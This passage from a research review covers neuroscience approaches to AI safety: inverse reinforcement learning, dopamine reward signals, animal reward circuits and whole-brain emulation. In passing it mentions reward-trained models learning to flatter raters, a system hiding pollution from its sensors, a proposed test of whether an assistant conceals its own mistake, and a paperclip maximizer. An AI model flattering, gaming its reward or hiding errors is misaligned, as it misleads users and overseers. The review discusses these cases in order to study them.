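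Using brain responses as a reward might make a model more manipulative than rewarding it for people's considered judgements. Systems trained on people's ratings can learn to flatter, because people tend to rate flattery highly. Someone who notices the flattery can change the rating, but can't so easily change their immediate neural response to praise. It would then be an advantage that behaviour filters out part of what happens in the brain.

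Another objection is that this work could make AI harder to regulate. McCay (2026), introducing a talk with Michael Bain and Avinash Singh, describes what he and Bain call the "neural democratisation" of AI. Better neurotechnology could lead to better models of the brain, which could in turn lead to AI systems that learn from less data and use less energy. More companies and countries could then build frontier models, and governments would have more developers to regulate. McCay leaves open whether this will happen and whether gains in safety might outweigh it. So far, brain data has produced small improvements in small models, so neither the danger nor the benefit looks close. Those improvements have all been in capability, although the method's supporters recommend it for safety.

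### A study with a moral task

A fair test would need far more varied scenarios than those in the 2013 recordings. It would also need to measure a safety outcome and include a version of the model trained on the same people's behaviour without their brain data. The following design is a rough estimate of what that would take.

Twenty-four people, six in each of four countries, would each spend 12 hours in a scanner over eight sessions. They would read short stories in which a character could tell the truth, keep a promise or make a sacrifice to help someone. Some stories would involve deliberate harm and others accidental harm. Participants would rate how wrong the character's action was and, on some trials, say what the character believed. At two stories a minute, each person would see 1,200 different stories and have time for 240 repeats, which researchers could use to calculate noise ceilings.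 If everyone saw the same 200 stories and only one person in each country saw each remaining story, the study would cover 6,200 stories. The 288 hours of scanning would cost about $200,000 at $700 an hour.

Because moral views vary so much, this design needs more people than the eight who listened to stories, and still needs enough hours with each person to fit a good encoding model. Although even 24 people can't represent humanity, they could show whether brain data helps a model predict the judgements of people who were never scanned.

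Researchers would then train five versions of one language model on the same stories:

- with the correct answers to factual questions about each story;
- with the participants' ratings, response times and written explanations as well;
- with all of that and their fMRI;
- with all of that and fMRI shuffled between stories;
- with the behavioural data and the internal activity of a larger language model in place of fMRI.

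The comparison between the second and third versions matters most, because it isolates what the scans add to everything the same people did and said. The fifth version is included because a text model did so well as a teacher in the speech experiments.

The tests should include kinds of moral problem that were absent from training, judged by new people in the same countries. They should also measure conduct, because a model can answer moral questions well and still behave badly when it has something to gain. For instance, the model could act as an assistant that has made a serious mistake and would score higher by hiding it, and the test would measure how often it told the user.

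Unstable training would make the versions hard to compare. If results varied between runs by 8 points, as they did for BERT-large, researchers would need about 250 runs of each version to detect a 2-point difference reliably. Finding a more stable training procedure before scanning anyone would be sensible.

Researchers could repeat Karpov and colleagues' experiment on recordings that already exist. *The Moral Foundations MRI Collection* (Hopp, Youk and colleagues, 2026) contains scans of 152 people in several countries judging the same written moral scenarios. Averaging over 152 people instead of 39 would roughly halve the noise in the responses they share. Researchers could run the experiment once with whole-brain averages and once with individual voxels from the regions that respond differently to intentional and accidental acts. If neither version brought the models closer to the brain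 data, it would be hard to justify spending $200,000 on new scans before finding out why.

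## Inferring what brains are rewarded for

The waste-management system dumped pollution out of its sensors' range because its designers had written down the wrong reward function. If researchers could work out what human brains treat as rewarding, designers might have a better starting point than their own lists of goals. A reward function is also far more compact than a record of everything a brain does, and it might still apply in situations that nobody recorded.

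The standard method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead finds behaviour that earns a high total from a given reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, recounts that Ng and Russell gave two reasons in 2000 for inferring rewards from behaviour: to model how people and animals learn, and to build agents that could do a job well after watching an expert do it.

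The main obstacle is identifiability, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and some of them imply opposite things about what an AI system should do.

### When opposite preferences look the same

One kind of ambiguity is fairly mild. Suppose that a reward function r explains how someone moves between rooms. Now give each room s an arbitrary number Φ(s), pay that amount as a bonus for entering the room, and charge it again on leaving:

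r̃ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next room and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The bonuses and charges cancel over a whole journey, so the best route stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general result that behaviour alone determines a reward function only up to an adjustment of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from small tables of states to much more general sets of states.

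The cancellation can fail when an observer applies what they learned to another building. Observers often infer a fixed reward for each action in each room, which includes a bonus for the room that action led to in the original building. If the same action leads to a different room in the new building, the bonus no longer matches the penalty for leaving that room, and relying on the learned reward may lead to bad choices. Watching the person in several buildings helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that observing behaviour in sufficiently different environments guarantees that the learned reward will transfer, even if some ambiguity remains.

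Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a worse ambiguity that no number of environments can remove. People make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both the reward function R and the *planner* p that turns it into behaviour. The planner contains all of a person's rationality, biases and blind spots. The observer sees only the combined result, the policy π = p(R).

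Take a woman who chooses an apple over a slice of cake every lunchtime. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for the apple | Reward for the cake | How she chooses | What she eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | −1 | Takes the higher reward | Apple |
| Anti-rational | −1 | +1 | Takes the lower reward | Apple |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit, whatever the reward | Apple |

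Watching her choose between pears and biscuits wouldn't help, because the observer could add both foods to the table and reverse their signs in the second row. In general, if −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) for any planner p and reward function R. An AI system that acted on the first explanation would bring her apples, while one that acted on the second would bring her cake and treat her refusals as mistakes.

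Armstrong and Mindermann show that scientists' usual method of choosing between explanations, which is to prefer the simplest, doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The anti-rational explanation needs only two extra minus signs, so it is almost exactly as simple as the rational one. The indifferent explanation is probably simpler than the truth, because a true account of a person has to include many facts about their biases. In one experiment, for example, people who had just looked at the last digits of their social security number let those digits influence what they would pay for goods. The effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine, a difference that a realistic planner would have to reproduce.

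The argument that the true explanation is complicated is qualitative, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. Simplicity also depends on the programming language used to measure it, and someone could invent a strange language in which the true explanation is short. But the result about opposite signs is hard to avoid in any ordinary language.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People infer one another's preferences all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they could not have learned from any amount of observation. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and an AI system would need some too to infer people's preferences.

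The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, choosing better options more often:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

With values of +1 for the apple and −1 for the cake, and β = 1, the woman takes the apple 88 per cent of the time. Reversing both values and setting β = −1 gives the same result, so we can choose between the two explanations only by assuming that β is positive. That assumption seems safe for a choice of lunch. However, noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, and many aren't. If someone means to save money but overspends every payday, a researcher using this method would conclude that they prefer to run out of money by the end of the month.

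Researchers can instead build in particular biases, such as a tendency to discount the future too steeply, and estimate them together with the preferences. This works only for biases that someone has already described. A third approach, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), is to set a limit in advance on how far from optimal each person might be, and keep every reward function that fits those limits. A tight enough limit excludes the anti-rational explanation of the apples. It doesn't exclude indifference, because all behaviour is optimal for someone who gets no reward from anything. The observer also needs some basis for choosing the limit.

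Looking inside the agent adds data beyond its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this matters with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence to mean that he has the better hand. Her two possible reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but she is rational under both because her belief about Bob's cards differs too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this wider problem, in which an observer has to infer an agent's beliefs about the world as well as its rewards.

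If Alice were a computer program, a reader could look at the code to see how she decides. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50 per cent, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50 per cent. But the reader would have to know that a variable named "chance of winning" stands for her chance of winning. Neurons aren't labelled, so researchers who look inside a brain first have to establish what its signals mean.

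### Working backwards from dopamine

The best candidate for a signal with a known meaning comes from neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine. Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn from the *temporal-difference error*:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the total future reward the agent expects from situation s, with later rewards discounted. The error δ is a form of reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. It is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse.

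*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Schultz, Dayan and Montague connected this equation with the brain in 1997. In their macaques, between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons fired more when an unexpected reward arrived, fired less when an expected one didn't, and kept firing at the same rate when a reward was fully predicted. Later experiments showed that the signal affects learning. A rat that has learned to expect food after one cue normally learns nothing about a second cue presented with it, because the food is no surprise. When researchers stimulated the rat's dopamine neurons at that moment, it did learn about the second cue.

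If researchers could measure both δ and V, they could simply rearrange the equation:

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

Mineault and colleagues suggest that this might recover the brain's rewards without full inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a tone is followed by juice half the time and nothing else happens afterwards, so V(s′) = 0. If the monkey's expectation after the tone is V(s) = 0.5 and the juice produces an error of +0.5, the juice is worth 1. If no juice comes and the error is −0.5, the absence of juice is worth 0.

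Measuring δ alone isn't enough to infer the reward. The same errors of +0.5 and −0.5 would occur if juice were worth only 0.5, its absence were a punishment of −0.5, and the monkey expected an average reward of 0. As with the bonuses and charges earlier, subtracting Φ(s) from every V(s) exactly offsets the change in r, so δ stays the same. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of V, such as how hard the monkey will work after hearing the tone.

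Neural data does help with the more serious ambiguity about signs. An anti-rational monkey that hated juice would have the opposite prediction errors, so its dopamine neurons would have to fire more when things went worse than expected and also strengthen the behaviour that led to that outcome. The recordings don't strictly rule this out, but it requires a strange definition of "worse". It is also much easier to accept that animals learn to repeat what their brains register as good than to accept an assumption about how rational they are in general.

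A reward signal in the brain may differ from what a person values. Some researchers explain addiction by proposing that drugs keep triggering a prediction error even when the user fully expects them, although this is disputed. If they are right, a method that inferred rewards from dopamine would assign a high reward to cigarettes even for a smoker who wanted to quit. Choosing between the dopamine signal and the smoker's wish to quit would still require a normative assumption.

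### Three complications

Dopamine neurons differ in their genes, their activity and the regions they supply. Dudhabhate and Costa report that the pattern predicted by the equation is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Other dopamine neurons track movement or the recent history of rewards. Some respond when one reward replaces another of about the same value, even though the equation predicts no error in that case. A sensor that added all these signals together would therefore not measure δ.

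*Changing needs.* Water is very rewarding to a thirsty animal and worthless, or even unpleasant, to one that has had enough. A simple way to express this is to let h be the amount of water in the body and h* the ideal amount, and to define the reward as the improvement:

r = |h − h*| − |h′ − h*|

A drink of 1 unit is worth +1 if the body is 3 units short of water, but −1 if the body is already at its ideal level. Dopamine behaves somewhat like this, since its response to a particular reward falls as soon as the animal has had enough of that reward. Researchers who didn't measure the body's internal state, h, might average the two drinks and conclude that water is worth nothing. Mineault and colleagues add that the reward from food never quite saturates, because the body can store food as fat, and that reward functions change with age and social setting.

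This theory is disputed. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine in rats rises steadily as they approach a reward they fully expect, which the basic equation doesn't predict. A modest change to how V grows near the goal can account for that. Other results are harder to explain, including evidence that dopamine contributes to learning when there is no reward. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, so total learning over a fixed period didn't depend on the number of rewards. Standard models instead predict that more pairings of a cue with a reward will produce more learning.

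The mouse data in that study fitted a retrospective account, in which the brain looks back from a reward to find its cause. Another group reported evidence for prospective prediction errors from a task designed to decide between the two accounts. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that this conclusion was premature, because animals may treat different cues for the same reward as equivalent. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the standard framework significantly or to abandon it. Costa has published evidence for one of the alternatives, so others may be less ready for a change, but the dispute is real. If dopamine doesn't carry δ, rearranging the equation won't show what the brain is rewarded for.

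### Songbirds judging their own song

Song learning in young male zebra finches is an unusually clear example of a brain rewarding itself. A young bird memorises an adult tutor's song and then practises until his own matches it. He isn't fed for singing well, so, according to *Correctness is its own reward*, he has to construct a reward function internally.

Researchers have found several parts of the mechanism. Achiro, Shen and Bottjer (2017), in *Neural activity in cortico-basal ganglia circuits of juvenile songbirds encodes performance*, recorded neurons whose firing varied with how closely the bird's own syllables resembled the tutor's. Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014), in *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, studied a cortex-like area that receives input from hearing areas and connects to the dopamine neurons. Its neurons responded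 quickly to disruptive sounds when the bird was singing but not when it was silent, and damage to the area seriously impaired learning. The dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a note sounds better than the bird expected and fall quiet when it sounds worse.

This is the best available test of whether researchers can recover a reward function, because they know the answer in advance. They have a recording of the tutor, which has no equivalent for human values, and can calculate how similar any attempt is to it. If similarity is the reward, it should predict the dopamine signal once researchers account for what the bird expected.

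The songbird evidence also shows that a brain can have more than one reward function. In *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, bursts of song-like noise led birds to change the pitch of a syllable, as if the noise were a punishment. But when birds triggered the same noise by going to a particular place, they were drawn to that place. Fewer than 15 per cent of the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area connect to the song system, and those were the ones that signalled errors in singing. Anyone who inferred a single reward value for the noise would therefore be wrong about at least one of the two behaviours.

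Even within the song system, dopamine may have several functions. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* found signs that dopamine affects both how much effort a bird puts into singing and how it corrects mistakes.

### A need for company

The singing finch's reward depends on something he learned, whereas the need for social contact in mice seems to be mostly innate. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days and then reunited them for ten minutes. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent in contact with its sisters. This rebound stopped growing after five days of isolation, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the need. The strength of the rebound differed greatly among six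 strains of mouse, which points to a genetic influence.

The researchers then used a tiny microscope to record neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, and found two separate groups. "Isolation neurons" were active while a mouse was alone and quickly fell silent when a companion arrived. "Reunion neurons" did the opposite. Most reunion neurons were of a type that inhibits other cells, and some connected directly to the isolation neurons.

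Switching the neurons on and off gave much stronger evidence than recording them. Activating the isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek more contact, and longer activation before a meeting produced a larger rebound. The mice also avoided a chamber where researchers activated these neurons, so the activity was apparently unpleasant. Silencing the neurons reduced the rebound after isolation. Activating the reunion neurons made isolated mice seek less contact, and they preferred the chamber where this happened. But silencing the reunion neurons didn't increase the rebound. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the neurons or that other mechanisms also satisfy the need.

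These experiments address the problem of opposite signs about as well as any so far. The evidence is still only behaviour, so concluding that a mouse dislikes the activity because it avoids a chamber requires an assumption. But choosing between two chambers is so simple that planning errors are unlikely to explain the avoidance.

The circuit responds to soft touch even when no other mouse is present, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes to copy it. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider, but not touch them, became as needy as mice that were completely alone. Isolated mice needed less company after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, but not after running through a bare one. In the recordings, the cloth inhibited more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and excited about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons, though these percentages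 come from only 15 and 27 neurons respectively. The preference for cloth also appeared in a highly sociable strain but not in a less sociable one.

In the sociable strain, then, the brain seems to reward soft touch, which in nature nearly always comes from another mouse. An AI system with a faithful copy of this reward function might fill its surroundings with cloth, making the same kind of mistake as the waste-management system. Evolution can use soft touch as a substitute for contact with other mice because mice seldom find cloth tunnels, but a capable AI system could build them.

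Mineault and colleagues see a different safety benefit in needs that can be satisfied. In a well-known thought experiment, an extremely capable system whose goal is to make paperclips converts everything on Earth into them, including people. If each additional paperclip brought it less reward, it would have less reason to continue. This is a good reason to consider such rewards, but engineers can write a reward that levels off at a thousand paperclips without studying brains. Even with that reward, the system might go to great lengths to make certain that it had a thousand.

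### What fMRI can add in people

Unlike mice and finches, people can say what they want, and researchers can use fMRI to compare those reports with activity across the whole brain. Researchers have found signals resembling prediction errors in the human ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. They have also inferred people's rewards from behaviour and looked for regions whose activity follows the inferred values. Such evidence can show that money, food and praise affect overlapping regions, or that a region responds to a loss in one task but not in another.

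fMRI can't reveal a circuit like the one in the mice. The isolation and reunion neurons lie in the same small nucleus and respond in opposite directions, so a voxel containing both could show no change while a mouse went from lonely to satisfied. The blood response is also too slow to separate an expectation from the error that follows moments later, unless the experiment spaces them out. Without that spacing, any recovered r would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the blood response.

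EEG is fast enough to detect prediction errors. *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* used it and found several at about the same time, each based on a different way of representing the task. Kishida and colleagues (cited by Dudhabhate and Costa) measured dopamine directly in the human striatum and found prediction errors about the actual reward superimposed on errors about the reward the person might have had. Even a direct measurement in people can therefore combine several quantities that researchers would have to separate.

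Human studies of reward are also limited by their tasks. Most use gambling games or small cash prizes, which isolate one mechanism at a time. Mineault and colleagues consider these tasks poorly suited to discovering what people find rewarding in itself, and call for studies of more natural decisions. Conditioning inverse reinforcement learning on brain data could help, but they think hardly anyone has explored it.

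### The same problem with loss functions

Researchers face a similar problem when they try to infer what the brain's sensory areas learned to do. The usual method is to train artificial networks with different loss functions and see which network's internal activity best predicts brain recordings. If a network trained to recognise objects predicts activity in the visual cortex better than one trained to judge distances, perhaps the cortex developed to recognise objects.

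Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks models in this way. In principle, developers could keep adjusting a model to raise its score and so move gradually towards the brain's own loss function. But when Mineault and colleagues plotted the visual scores for nine datasets, they found that these had stayed roughly flat over the six years before the roadmap appeared in 2024, while models improved enormously at most other things. (They ordered the models by submission number, which only approximates the date.)

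They offer three possible reasons. The models may be too alike, since engineers built most of them for similar purposes. The scores may be too noisy, because small changes in the evaluation can alter the ranking. Or the scores may not distinguish between loss functions. As an example of the third, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain responses of people listening to English podcasts, although the listeners spoke only English and presumably weren't translating from German.

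A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose that an encoding model predicts responses as w · φ₁(x), using one network's features, and that a second network's features are a reversible mixture of them, so that φ₂(x) = Aφ₁(x) for some invertible matrix A. Then for any weights w,

w · φ₁(x) = (A⁻ᵀw) · φ₂(x)

The second network can match every prediction of the first by using different weights, so with unlimited data the two would get identical scores, whatever tasks they had been trained on.

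Newer work hasn't settled the question for vision, since comparisons of adversarially trained networks with monkey neurons still give mixed results. But brain data can rule out bad candidates, and deep networks predict activity in the visual cortex better than older computer vision methods. To choose between the good candidates, Mineault and colleagues recommend testing a wider range of models on pictures the models disagree about. They also recommend experiments that intervene in the brain, as researchers have begun to do in flies.

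### Byrnes's case for innate drives

If adult brains are this hard to decode, it may be better to study what they started with. Steven Byrnes, whose account Mineault and colleagues summarise, divides the brain into two subsystems. The *learning subsystem* includes the neocortex and parts of the striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It makes up 96 per cent of the brain by his rough estimate, and all its content is learned during the animal's lifetime. The *steering subsystem* includes large parts of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The genome specifies its circuits, apart from some simple calibration, and these circuits send the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

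Byrnes concludes that researchers should study the brain's learning algorithm, the experience it learns from and, above all, its innate drives. He argues against trying to understand an adult's cortex directly, because a lifetime of learning has made it too complicated. In his account of social instincts, a few innate drives provide the rewards from which the learning subsystem gradually builds adult altruism, cooperation and moral intuition. Working out how this happens is among his highest priorities.

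The mouse experiments support part of this. Liu and colleagues found a social drive in the hypothalamus. The cells involved have recognisable genetic markers and are organised much like the circuits for hunger and thirst. Recent atlases of the brain's cells also show that most genetic variety among cell types lies below the cortex, as one would expect if the detailed instructions that evolved were located there.

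The connections between brain areas make the division between learned and innate look less clean. The isolation neurons receive input from the hippocampus and part of the prefrontal cortex, which are both on the learning side. In songbirds, a cortex-like area helps to calculate the reward, using a memory of the tutor. Byrnes's scheme can account for this if the drive to copy a tutor is innate and only the song is learned. But then fully understanding the innate part still wouldn't be enough to predict what a particular bird will sing. Similarly, if people have an inborn drive to win the approval of those they admire, its effect on their values will depend a good deal on whom they admire.

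Circuits for touch also don't explain morality on their own. A genome can specify a connection from the skin to the hypothalamus, but it can't contain a description of a particular friend, or of a stranger in a newspaper story whose misfortune makes the reader feel guilty. A simple innate circuit has to respond to ideas that the cortex learned, and nobody has traced that link in any animal. For now, Byrnes's proposal identifies a plausible place to look, but the drives that researchers can describe are the ones least like human ethics.

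Mineault and colleagues also doubt that human drives are the right ones for AI systems, because agents that want the same things may compete for them. They would prefer people and AI systems to have complementary roles.

### Recovering one social drive

Social need in mice is a good place to attempt a full recovery, because researchers already know where to record and roughly what the animals sense. The experiment would have to measure δ, V and the animal's current need together, which Liu and colleagues didn't set out to do. They measured dopamine release on reunion in only three mice of the sociable strain. The plan below is a rough estimate.

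The experiment would use twenty-four female mice, half from the sociable strain and half from the less sociable one. Each mouse would take part in ten sessions, two after each of five lengths of isolation: none, six hours, one day, three days and five days. With a few days of company between sessions, this would take about two months. Isolation is unpleasant for mice, so an ethics committee would have to consider whether all ten sessions were necessary.

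Each session would have 60 trials. In each trial, one of three tones would signal a 0, 50 or 100 per cent chance of 20 seconds with a sister. This would add up to about ten minutes of contact, short enough to leave some of the mouse's need for contact unsatisfied after a long isolation. Optical fibres would track dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens and the activity of the isolation neurons, while cameras recorded each touch.

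Researchers would estimate V by letting the mice choose between a tone and various amounts of sugar water. They would give the mice unexpected drops of sugar water to calibrate the dopamine signal in the same units. They would then calculate the reward from each contact using the rearranged equation, and could fit that reward as a function of touch, smell, sound and current need.

In some extra sessions, contacts would be half as frequent. If the retrospective account of dopamine is right, the mice should learn about twice as much from each contact, and researchers would need to replace the equation before trusting the results.

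The fitted reward function should then predict what the mice do in situations not used to fit it: a sister behind a perforated divider, a cloth tunnel, and artificial activation of the isolation neurons in a mouse that has company. Researchers would compare its predictions with those of a reward function inferred from behaviour alone. With twenty-four mice, they could reliably detect a within-mouse difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, but with twelve in each group, they could detect only a very large difference between the strains.

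The recordings would add something for this drive only if the neural version predicted better than the behavioural one. In that case, the neural version should also indicate how much of a sister's value a piece of cloth can replace, which designers would need to know before giving a machine a similar drive.

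## Simulating a whole nervous system

Recovering one social drive from mice would take months, and people have many drives. Some researchers would rather simulate a whole nervous system, which wouldn't require knowing which circuits make it safe. Mineault and colleagues report that participants in a recent workshop judged this potentially the most valuable contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

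The argument depends on what counts as a copy. Zanichelli and colleagues use a distinction that Sandberg and Bostrom drew in 2008. A *simulation* produces the same outputs as the original by any means, while an *emulation* produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but its answer to a question about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary will probably be made up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

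There are two main ways to build such a model. To build a *biophysical model*, researchers map the connectome (the complete wiring diagram of neurons and synapses), add the electrical properties of the cells, and run the simulation. To build an *embodied digital twin*, they train a network to reproduce recorded brain activity and movement, and use it to control a virtual body. Biophysical models are closer to emulation, but they need data that is much harder to get.

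### A fly brain built from its wiring

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of an adult fruit fly's brain in four steps:

1. They took 127,400 neurons and about 50 million connections from a connectome based on electron microscope images.
2. They used predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits other neurons.
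3. They treated each neuron as a *leaky integrate-and-fire* unit. Its voltage moves up or down with each input, drifts back towards a resting level, and triggers a spike if it reaches a threshold.
4. They made chosen sensory neurons fire and observed which other neurons fired as a result.

When neuron i fires, the voltage of neuron j changes by

Δvⱼ = sᵢ · nᵢⱼ · W

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron i to neuron j, sᵢ is +1 if neuron i is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory, and W is the effect of one synapse. W was the only number the researchers had to choose themselves.

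With the real wiring, activating the sugar-sensing neurons triggered a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) in every simulation. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, the motor neuron fired in only one simulation out of 100. The comparison somewhat favours the real wiring, because they had chosen W to make sugar activate that neuron.

A better test used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four of them also made the fly lift its proboscis. The model was right about 95 per cent of the types. Always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 87 per cent, but would have missed all 14 types that had an effect, 10 of which the model found.

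Some of the model's mistakes seem to come from its simplifications. One type of neuron, called Phantom, makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits feeding. The model missed this effect because its neurons are all silent until something activates them, so Phantom had nothing to inhibit. It also missed the role of a type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the model leaves out.

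The second omission matters more for safety than one would guess from the score. The missing signals help set hunger, arousal and mood. A model without them can reproduce how a fly responds to sugar but not why a well-fed fly ignores it, and a safe copy of a person would need to get such reasons right.

### A virtual rat that learned from movement

In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) modelled how rats move without using a wiring diagram. They tracked the posture of freely moving rats in three dimensions while recording neurons in the motor cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure involved in movement. They then built a virtual rat in a physics simulator and trained an artificial network by trial and error to make it move as the real rats had.

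The network learned what engineers call *inverse dynamics*, which means working out the forces needed to get from one posture to the next:

joint forces = π(current posture, desired next posture)

*A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* describes a virtual rat with 67 bones. At every time step, its controller receives 148 numbers about the rat's joints and sets 38 forces.

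Aldarondo and colleagues then compared the network's internal activity with the recordings. The network predicted the activity of the rats' neurons better than any feature of the rats' movements did. The researchers later found a bug that had excluded many neurons. Their *Author Correction* (2025) reports that they repeated the analysis with 2,654 neurons from the striatum, up from 1,249, and 1,177 from the motor cortex, up from 843, and that the conclusions didn't change.

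The result is impressive because the network learned only from movement, and nothing in its training forced its activity to resemble a brain's. However, the researchers supplied each target posture from the real rat's movements, so the virtual rat can rear up or groom itself but cannot choose to do either. The twins that Mineault and colleagues propose would also learn from neural recordings and would have to choose their own actions.

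### Newer maps of flies, fish and mice

The fly data have improved quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues list finished connectomes of a female fly's brain and of a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes running a connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single programmable chip, so computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to simulating a fly's nervous system. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the brain's wiring to control a body.

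*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) applies Shiu and colleagues' equations to a female fly's brain and nerve cord without adjusting any parameters. The wiring data still contain errors. In this map, Kenyon cells, which help flies remember smells, have about 37 outgoing connections each, compared with about 200 in an earlier map. A model with that flaw might still walk normally but have a poor memory. There have also been claims of success that the evidence doesn't support. Carboncopies, a foundation that supports brain emulation, lists an item entitled "No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded".

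Larval zebrafish are good candidates for simulation because they are small and transparent, so microscopes can record about 80 per cent of the brain at once. Researchers have imaged several whole zebrafish brains in enough detail to see synapses, but were still correcting the reconstructions in 2025. Models constrained by partial wiring maps already predict activity in the circuit that holds the eyes steady.

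For mice, the main advance is a dataset presented in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025). The researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while an awake mouse watched videos, then mapped the same piece of its cortex under an electron microscope. According to the project's website, MICrONS Explorer, the piece measures 1.4 by 0.87 by 0.84 millimetres and contains more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses.

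Having both wiring and activity data from one animal is rare and valuable because researchers can test whether wiring predicts what neurons do. But people have proofread only some of the neurons, and many connections leave the mapped volume. The map covers about 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain (Naddaf, 2025, *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail*). It also comes from visual areas, so it is more useful for studying robust perception than motives.

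The table combines Zanichelli and colleagues' survey of the available data with Mineault and colleagues' estimates of how many dimensions neural activity has, a measure explained below.

| Animal | Wiring mapped by 2025 | Most neurons recorded at once | Estimated dimensions of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | About ten maps | About 50% | About 30 |
| Fruit fly | Whole brain, and whole central nervous system | Tens of thousands | No estimate |
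| Larval zebrafish | Whole brains imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain | Hundreds |
| Mouse | About 1 mm³ of cortex | About a million, or 1% | 10,000 to 1 million |
| Human | About 1 mm³ of cortex, mostly uncorrected | Tiny samples in patients | No estimate |

### The cost of a human connectome

Mineault and colleagues estimate that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 50,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. At the fastest speed they found, four microscopes could image a cubic millimetre in five weeks, which is 20 microscope-weeks. A human brain has a volume of about 1.3 million cubic millimetres, and a decade has 520 weeks:

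1,300,000 × 20 / 520 = 50,000 microscopes

Imaging a brain costs less than reconstructing its neurons from the images. Software traces each neuron, and people then correct its mistakes. Correcting the adult fly connectome took 33 person-years. One projection for a mouse was 300,000 to 1 million person-years of correction, which would take up over 97 per cent of the budget. Mineault and colleagues scale up by volume and estimate a cost of $20–59 trillion for a human brain.

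That figure is somewhat dated. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, with newer software, proofreading costs about as much as imaging. If proofreading cost no more than the rest of the project, the human total would fall to about 6 per cent of the earlier estimate, or $1.2–3.5 trillion. A bigger saving might come from labelling each neuron with its own combination of molecules, so that cheaper optical microscopes could tell neurons apart. Mineault and colleagues think this could bring a human connectome below $1 billion within ten years. That is very optimistic. Even at their hoped-for price of $1 million per cubic centimetre, the 1,300 cubic centimetres of a human brain would cost $1.3 billion, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain this way.

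A finished wiring map would still leave out how strong each synapse is, how it changes with learning, and how chemical signals travel outside synapses. In *C. elegans*, Randi and co-workers stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring. Researchers have had a map of this animal's 302 neurons since 1986 and still can't reproduce its full behaviour, so a human connectome would probably not be enough to reproduce human behaviour.

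### How many dimensions does brain activity have?

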